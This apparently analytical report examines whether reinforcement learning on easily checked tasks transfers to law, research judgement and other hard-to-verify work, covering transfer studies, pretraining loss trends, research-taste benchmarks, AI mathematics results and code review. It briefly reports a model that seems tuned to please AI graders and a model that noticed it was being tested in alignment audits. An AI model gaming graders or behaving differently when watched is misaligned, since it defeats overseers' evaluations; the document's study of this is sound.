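Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked cheaply, while much of the work in law, medicine and research cannot. If a lawyer charged $100 to read each answer, scoring 96,000 answers (the number in one of Plesner and colleagues' medical runs) would cost $9.6 million. A developer could avoid much of that bill if RL on mathematics also made a model better at law. Toner's guess about modest hand-made datasets depended on this kind of transfer.

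Researchers can measure such transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Two controlled studies from 2025 did this.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, and trained the other to imitate a larger model's correct solutions.

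| Test | Before training | After RL on mathematics | After imitation on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
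| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RL on mathematics raised every score. Imitation raised the mathematics scores almost as much but lowered six of the other eight. One reason for the difference may be that RL changed less of the model. When Huan and colleagues compared word choices before and after training, RL had mostly shifted words that organize an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation had shifted many words unrelated to the task. They also examined more than 20 published models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved elsewhere, but that the ones trained by RL transferred better.

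Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on the other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the RL model, this gives 79.6% on the four tests of non-mathematical reasoning and 29.3% on the last four tests in the table. Each figure depends heavily on one test. Recalculated from the published scores, the first falls to about 15% without ACPBench, and the second falls to about 5% without CoQA.

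The gains on those two tests may not reflect better reasoning. A model that has never learned to answer questions in a set format can score badly because the grader can't find its answer, and almost any training that fixes this will raise the score. Imitation raised the planning score slightly more than RL did, which fits this explanation. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are better evidence of transfer. The score on medical questions rose by only 2.6 points.

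Answers to all of these tests are easy to verify. HeadQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, whose answers are much easier to grade than advice to a patient.

### Training on six subjects separately

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared more subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and reading tables. They used RL to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each subject, and further copies on all 18,000 problems combined.

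The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it trained on a different subject. It improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Training on other subjects helped with easy tests of mathematics and programming, helped considerably less with the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench, and did almost nothing for the hardest tests.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference between subjects. The models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on any subject could bring out skills they already had. One test partly supports this. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the 7-billion-parameter model solved about as many before RL as it did after RL on the full Guru collection. On zebra puzzles, where clues determine which person lives in which house, RL let the models solve puzzles they had previously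 missed even with many attempts. But the larger model also did better on AIME after RL at every number of attempts, so RL may have done more than bring out its existing skills.

If the explanation is right, RL on mathematics should help most with hard-to-verify subjects that people have written about at length. Results in law and medicine might then resemble those in science more than those on zebra puzzles. RL on mathematics might help less with deciding which research project to abandon, because people seldom write down how they make such decisions.

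The table compares the larger model trained on the full Guru collection with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another group trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics.

| Test | Guru, six subjects | Open-Reasoner-Zero, mainly mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 50.6 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.3 | 22.0 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 45.2 | 0.5 |
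| HiTab (tables) | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| FinQA (financial tables) | 46.1 | 45.2 |

The mathematics model did better at science than the model trained on science. It scored close to zero on zebra puzzles, even though the test gives partial credit and guesses should earn something. This suggests that the model often gave no answer the grader could read, so the score may not show a complete failure to transfer.

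Two of the tests, HiTab and FinQA, involve tables. Guru's training included HiTab problems, and its model led on that test by almost 19 points. It led by less than one point on FinQA, which was not in the training collection. The models differ in more than the subjects they were trained on, so the comparison is only suggestive, but training on tables seems to have taught one kind of table problem far better than another. A developer who buys a verifier for one kind of legal question may likewise get little improvement on other kinds.

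Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model for 200 steps on either their full set of mathematics problems or mainly the hard ones. Using mainly hard problems instead of the full set raised its best AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its best score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers tend to drop tasks that a model already solves most of the time, so the problems they choose to best improve mathematics may help less in other subjects.

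For each subject, training on all six together worked about as well as training on that subject alone, or better, although the combined run also had six times as many problems. Adding subjects seems to cause little interference. But each subject still needs a verifier, which can require more resources, as it did for science in Cheng and colleagues' study. Programs could check the other five subjects by matching answers or running tests, but science answers varied so much in form that a small language model had to judge them. Because both the science questions and the judge were less reliable, the researchers filtered more strictly and kept only 3,600 of 232,000 questions, compared with 54,400 of about 162,000 in mathematics.

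### Ord's prediction that gains will be deep but narrow

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord bases his guess that RL's effects will be narrow partly on the game-playing systems of the 2010s, which learned single skills in great depth. For example, a program that played Go better than any human could not play noughts and crosses. DeepMind had hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but training on one usually made it harder to learn another.

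Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about fashion, Ming dynasty politics and thousands of other topics that no developer had specifically chosen. A higher score on one benchmark therefore tended to come with improvement in areas nobody had tested. Ord hypothesizes that this link will weaken as RL takes up more of training, and that users will discover fewer abilities that the developer hadn't planned.

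Huan and colleagues' results count against the most extreme version of Ord's prediction, since RL on mathematics improved programming and science instead of impeding them. The Atari systems learned each game from scratch, while a language model already has broad knowledge that RL can draw on. Cheng and colleagues' results fit the prediction better, especially the weak transfer to logic and the worse performance on easy programming tasks. But Ord's prediction concerns RL on far more than a few thousand problems, so neither study tests it fully.

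Some evidence from leading models also fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress around the time that reasoning models appeared. The one based on the benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL may not have focused on this setup. A program can easily score WeirdML, so if that explanation is right, easy verification did not speed up progress on work that developers weren't training on.

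### Taste and judgement

AI researchers use *taste* to mean good instincts and sensible choices in cases that aren't straightforward. Greenblatt makes the related claim that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from RL in the subject itself, and carries over poorly to other subjects. If so, taste would improve more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks, which developers can train with tests that are easy to run.

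The evidence comes from Greenblatt's attempts to automate research in early 2026. In one, a model tried to improve something that AI researchers had already optimized well. It made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, but it spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding and choosing between ideas. These are one person's observations of models that have since been replaced. Greenblatt offers the account of where taste comes from as only one possible explanation.

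The two transfer studies barely test whether training on easily checked subjects improves taste. They grade outputs against stored answers, which are most useful where everyone agrees on what is right, while taste matters most where people disagree. The weak transfer to logic and tables is consistent with Greenblatt's view, but it is only slight evidence for it because solving a zebra puzzle takes little judgement.

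A direct test would be affordable because experts would need to score only the outputs in the final test, not every training attempt. Suppose Huan and colleagues' model wrote 100 research plans before RL on mathematics and 100 afterwards, and three experts graded each plan at $100 per grade. The test would cost $60,000 and would show whether experts preferred the later plans, but not whether the research would succeed.

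### Pretraining as a route that needs no verifier

Pretraining avoids the need to score attempts because the text itself contains the answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

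loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

If the model always gave the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. Calculating this loss doesn't require anyone to judge whether the text is true or useful, so a model can learn from legal opinions and medical case reports even if scoring its own legal or medical advice would be very expensive.

By this measure, OpenAI's models have recently improved much faster. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. The geometric mean probability given to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from o3's loss of 0.902 to 0.761 would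 take more than six years at the old pace and about 11 months at the new one.

The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the new pace may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens.

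Anthropic's figures make a pure artefact less likely. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three very strong internal models", 2026) reports losses of 0.279 in February 2025, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The loss fell almost as much in the last seven months as in the previous fourteen. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so their figures can't be compared directly.

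### What lower loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers pretraining loss an incomplete measure of ability because it does not depend on RL (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how much ability it can miss. The score in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

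| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss still rises 52% as fast as the best models improve overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

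Capability indices rely heavily on tests whose answers are easy to check, so they may favour the skills that RL can easily train and measure little of a model's taste. Experts could test Greenblatt's view by comparing the judgement of GPT-4.5 and o3 in subjects where neither model had much RL. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, while o3 has the higher score, with a larger contribution from RL. If taste comes mainly from pretraining, experts should prefer GPT-4.5's judgement in those subjects despite its lower score.

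Better pretraining could also make later training carry over more widely. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's comparison of four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the weakest pretrained model to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan sees this as early evidence that stronger pretrained models generalize better from training in good behaviour. But the strongest model was the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score.

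Faster pretraining could therefore bring progress on work that is expensive to check without a matching increase in spending on verifiers. The size of that progress is unknown, because OpenAI measured its loss on code, which already has cheap verifiers, and a model that predicts code better may not give equally better legal advice. A model also lowers its loss by predicting doctors' mistakes, not only their insights. Ord expects models that learn mainly from human writing to improve more slowly once they reach the top of the human range, where there are no better examples to copy.

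The acceleration has yet to appear even on benchmarks. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"), two capability indices show no change of pace matching the one in the loss. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores in the years when the loss was almost flat. Developers also train this skill with RL, and so with verifiers.

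## What frontier systems do well, and whether it follows verification cost

In April 2026 Greenblatt wrote that the best AI models had become much better at one kind of software work than at most other things. This work is *easy and cheap to verify*, meaning that a program can score the result reliably and costs little to run, and it needs few ideas beyond those already on the internet. Rewriting an existing program so that it passes a known set of tests is a typical case.

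Greenblatt expressed the difference as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on checkable software tasks was about 20 times the horizon on METR's own suite, though a factor well over 100 also seemed plausible. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four. The horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. By these estimates, the same models could complete checkable software tasks about 40 to 60 times longer than the tasks picked at random.

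These estimates are rough. Greenblatt based them on demonstrations and personal trials, and put the horizon somewhere between a month and several years. They are also for a 50% success rate. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

In the trials, Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals and measurements, and AI agents then worked almost alone on two large software projects, doing 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One product came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, although it had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. On the AI research task, the agents made between a few days' and about a week's worth of progress, at least ten times less than on the software projects, but that task had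 few easy gains to find.

### Why a cheap check helps twice

Greenblatt's explanation is that an easy check helps at two stages. During development, the company can use it to score rollouts and compare training methods. In use, the model can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails, and repeat this for days. A bad decision then wastes some time instead of ruining the project, because a later test exposes it. On work without an easy check, models often make poor decisions and have trouble recognizing them.

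The second stage could produce a factor of 20 by itself. As in the p^h formula, suppose that one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. The length of job that a model completes half the time is then as follows, with the table giving the results for a model that gets 99% of its steps right:

steps at 50% success = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − chance of an uncorrected mistake per step)

| Share of mistakes that tests catch in time | Steps at 50% success |
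|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 95% | 1,386 |
| 99% | 6,931 |

Catching 19 mistakes out of 20 makes the horizon 20 times longer, although the model is no better at any single step. A long horizon on checkable work is therefore weak evidence that developers found the work easier to train models on. The table also shows why Greenblatt expected horizons on these tasks to grow faster and faster. Raising the share of mistakes caught from 95% to 99% multiplies the horizon by five, and a model that caught every mistake would have no limit on its horizon.

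This works only if the tests are easy to write and run and the model can improve the product a little at a time. Greenblatt notes that software with many parts running at once, or software built around difficult algorithms, is much harder to build this way. The tests also catch only the problems they check for. One reader of Greenblatt's post cited a critique of a C compiler (a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run) written by Claude, and said it was over 100,000 times slower than a real compiler.

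### Jobs that are easy to split

Another reader proposed a rival explanation, that these jobs are easy to divide among people who know little about the whole. The reader suggested instead measuring a project's length by its horizon, the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of workers could finish it if each spent only T hours on it before someone else took over.

Many jobs that would take one person years look short on this measure. When a team copies an existing program, a newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. People searching for security holes can each look in a different place and then concentrate on the most promising leads. The reader guessed that the models' true horizon on such work was a few days or a week. A huge team working this way would also make many mistakes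 in whatever the tests didn't cover and write code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what the models did.

On this view, RL on checkable tasks explains only part of the models' success, and less than half of it on the longest jobs. The reader therefore expected models to do worse on jobs that are harder to delegate, even if developers kept adding training tasks.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and accepted that the horizon on the reader's measure was probably a few days. But Greenblatt was considering models that cost between 1% and 100% as much as the people they replace, so wasteful division of labour would count against them, and suggested capping the total labour at about 100 times what the job normally needs. A one-week horizon would then be much more significant than one on the usual measure, and could be enough to speed up AI research considerably. Models may also become unusually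 good at divided work, since they can read a colleague's notes very quickly.

It is hard to tell whether AI systems do well at software because the work is easy to check or because it is easy to divide, since the tests that check a program also let strangers work on it together without breaking it. Other work has only one of these properties. A firm can easily divide 1,000 court judgments among many people to summarize, but someone has to read each judgment to check its summary. A proof that depends on a single idea is hard to divide, but a computer can check it.

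### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics also test whether AI systems can succeed at work that needs new ideas, which Greenblatt's category left out. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain but mathematically deep.

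That summer, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on their main results. The tokens cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes $2,000 as the limit for each problem. Even if Willison is right, each solution cost at most a fiftieth as much as the HAWK attack.

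The model translated its proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, only after finding the solutions. So it apparently didn't find them by trying one proof after another until Lean accepted one. This suggests that automatic checking helped the model less during use than it helps models write software. The model must have been good at choosing arguments that would work, whether it learned this from RL on checkable problems or from pretraining.

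On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Grossman reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 more within a day. In August, Willison had complained that OpenAI didn't reveal how many problems the model had failed to solve. For the October release, Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

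About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A mathematician has to check the other 400 or so. At one week each, that would take about eight years of specialist work. Mathematics is therefore quick to check only after a person or model has formalized it.

In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal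 Claude models.

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If ease of checking alone decided which problems AI solved, counterexamples should dominate, because a reader can often check one without following a long argument. AI also solved problems that required long proofs. This counts against a close link between success and the effort of checking by hand, but not against a looser link, since Lean makes long proofs easy to check too.

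Mathematicians also found new ideas in the results, or at least new uses for old ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique he had used in a few papers, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique was already in print, so the model arguably needed no idea that wasn't on the internet, but no mathematician had managed to find that it applied to these problems.

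Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result matters. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to grade the significance of its open problems. The problems in djbinder's ranking likewise mattered because mathematicians had been writing about them for years. The models didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects that people who understood the new ideas in them would find some. There is also no equivalent of Lean for judging how well someone explains results or opens new directions, and the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Grossman quotes, thinks the field will have to value these contributions more and solving problems less.

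### Choosing between research proposals

Judgments about which research is worth doing are among the hardest to verify. A reliable check would require carrying out the rival projects and waiting to see which turned out better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

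Experts often disagree about proposals. Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which excluded the closest calls from the test. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

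The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60% of pairs. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent work. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to that question. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The score also measures agreement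 with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

### Choosing experiments with a measurable result

A test with measured outcomes gave very different results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within five days.

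Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to propose experiments under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

for the same score. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

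Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. In the spring, Greenblatt had thought models were at least several years away from using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts, but on these eight problems it took about six months.

How fast this skill is improving depends on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring how much computing power they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration came from getting to a good result sooner.

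Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. At an assumed $2.50 per chip hour, the computing power for experiments would cost $100 for a full attempt and $6,400 for a group of 64 attempts. A large developer could train on thousands of problems at that price. *TasteVal* shows that models can choose experiments well when results arrive quickly and a program can score them. It doesn't test whether they can choose a project that takes a year and has no agreed measure of success.

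Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on *TasteVal*, while Sarah Wang found that it scored below chance on *TASTE*. Mowshowitz warns that leaked information may have helped it on *TasteVal*, and that the test may measure experimental design more than taste. The difference in results is consistent with an effect of verification cost, but also with simpler explanations. A model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next on *TasteVal*, but gets no feedback on *TASTE*.

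AI also did well on another measurable part of AI safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Claude, without supervision, training other models to score better on public tests of faults such as deception and flattery. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that AI agents reduced ten such faults in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So in the same field and the same month, AI beat experts where a program could score the results but fell short of them where the results could be judged only by opinion.

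### Work that people judge

Mathematics and research judgement fit the idea that AI does best at tasks whose outputs are easy to check. But AI has also improved at work that only people can score properly.

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR compared test results with reviewers' judgments of the same code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Reviewers read 15 of its submissions and found none that the projects could accept without substantial extra work.

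| Fault found by reviewers | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code | 64% | 50% |

The tests measured the main function directly. Other faults were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, so passing was weak evidence of quality in other respects, although four submissions is a very small sample. The reviewers roughly estimated that a submission that passed would still need 26 minutes of a person's work, about a third of the time for the whole task.

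METR suggested that RL on automatic scores might improve models more on what tests measure than on everything else. It also considered the milder possibility that documentation and code quality were improving at a similar pace but from a lower starting point. The projects had strict standards and hundreds of contributors, and the agent had only basic tools, so the result was not an upper limit even for models of the time.

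Later results favour the milder possibility. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tasks differ from METR's, so the two figures don't show a rise from zero to 49.1%. But some of the changes models write now meet maintainers' standards, which take a lot of work to check. The remaining failures may still be mostly about quality rather than function, but a single score can't show whether they are.

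The Remote Labor Index measures change better because it has scores from two dates. An agent succeeds on a project if people judge its freelance work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

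An increase of this size counts strongly against the idea that work has to be cheap to check before AI can improve at it quickly. It is weaker evidence against the claim that verification cost matters, because developers may have found a way around the expensive check, in which case its price didn't limit what the model could learn. Judging a finished project for an index is expensive, but a developer could have trained on similar projects by having a model grade them against a rubric for a few cents. A program can also check parts of a freelance project, such as whether a file opens or a drawing has the right dimensions. Alternatively, the improvement could have come from better pretraining or carried over from software.

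Some models are still better at solving problems than at satisfying the people who use them. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says it seemed very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, supported by mostly negative comments from other users, but it is what we would expect if a developer had relied heavily in training on AI graders that captured only part of what people want.

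### Other things that cheaply checked work has in common

Software and mathematics are easy to verify, but they also differ from most other work in how much training data exists, how much developers want AI systems to improve at them, and how well anyone can measure progress.

Pretraining data includes an enormous amount of code and mathematics, which Cheng and colleagues suggested as a reason why RL on any subject improved both. The timing also suggests that pretraining helped, since most of the mathematical results came after OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026. However, researchers also discuss AI safety at length in public, and that didn't help models much on *TASTE*. Perhaps they seldom publish the comparisons the test requires, such as why a group chose one project and dropped another.

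Commercial demand is a good explanation for software. Customers pay for coding agents, so developers buy more training tasks and spend more on improving the agents. Demand explains the Riemann hypothesis and the October manuscripts much less well. If it alone determined what AI learned, legal advice should have moved ahead of pure mathematics, because far more people pay for it. AI companies do gain prestige from famous proofs, though, and they may expect mathematical skill to carry over to work that sells.

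The splitting explanation also fits mathematics poorly, because OpenAI's model produced most of its October results from a single prompt rather than from a job that thousands of strangers could have shared. The model may still have divided the work internally, and a long proof can consist of many separate lemmas. The best test would be work that is easy to split but hard to check, such as summarizing the 1,000 court judgments. If models were as far ahead on that work as they are in rewriting software, splitting would be the better explanation.

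Measurement is the hardest problem to remove, because progress is also easier to measure on tasks that are easy to check. A developer can run a model on a thousand new mathematics problems overnight and detect an improvement of a point or two. On *TASTE*, a real improvement of eight points would fall within the ten-point margin of error. Cutting that margin to three points would take about 1,000 pairs instead of 92, with several experts reading and discussing the proposals. Some of the apparent lack of progress in research judgement may therefore come from having too little data to detect progress.

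The same bias affects measures of AI's real-world output. METR found that submissions to a major archive of research papers had doubled in some areas of mathematics in less than a year, but that their value was difficult to estimate. In computer security, databases of known vulnerabilities were growing much faster than databases of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. In both fields, the faster-growing number is easier to count, because the slower one depends on what other people do with the discovery, which takes longer to find out and more work to record.

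## Field studies: how checking limits the use of AI output

A company may have an AI system that can do a job and still not use it, because an employee has to check the result. Giving the job to the system pays only if

cost of the model's work + cost of the check + expected loss from missed errors < cost of doing the job by hand

Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs four hours to change a payments program, so doing it by hand costs $400. A model does it for $10, and a colleague spends two hours reviewing the result. One in ten of the model's changes has a serious fault, the reviewer catches nine out of ten of these, and each one that slips through costs $5,000. The expected loss is therefore 1% of $5,000, or $50. (To keep the sums simple, the example ignores the programmer's own mistakes.)

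| | Starting point | Model ten times cheaper | Review twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's work | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| Check | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $260 | $251 | $160 |

Cutting the model's price tenfold would lower the total by only 3.5%, and the change would still cost $250 if the model were free. If the programmer could make the change in two hours, for $200, delegating it wouldn't save money even with a free model. Unreliable work also multiplies the cost of checking. If the reviewer had to send back half of the attempts, each finished change would need two attempts and two reviews on average, raising the total to $470.

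If the company skipped the review, it would pay $10 for the model and lose $500 on average from faults, which is worse than doing the job by hand. But if a fault cost $500 instead of $5,000, the unreviewed change would cost $60 in total and the reviewed one $215. Checking therefore limits the use of AI mainly where mistakes are expensive.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

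To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. Some of the remaining increase may have come from AI too, for example because better models reached everyone at once, so they put the effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

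By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. That is about $19 per pull request, less than the cost of 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Multiplying these shares by the total shows that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that nobody but the author reviewed rose about ninefold.

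Careful human review was therefore scarce, but it didn't limit the company's output, because the company accepted more code without it. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, which they treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but total pull requests per developer rose faster. The finding is weak evidence against hidden defects, since programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code.

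Checking did slow down the work that people still reviewed. After a human reviewer first responded, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

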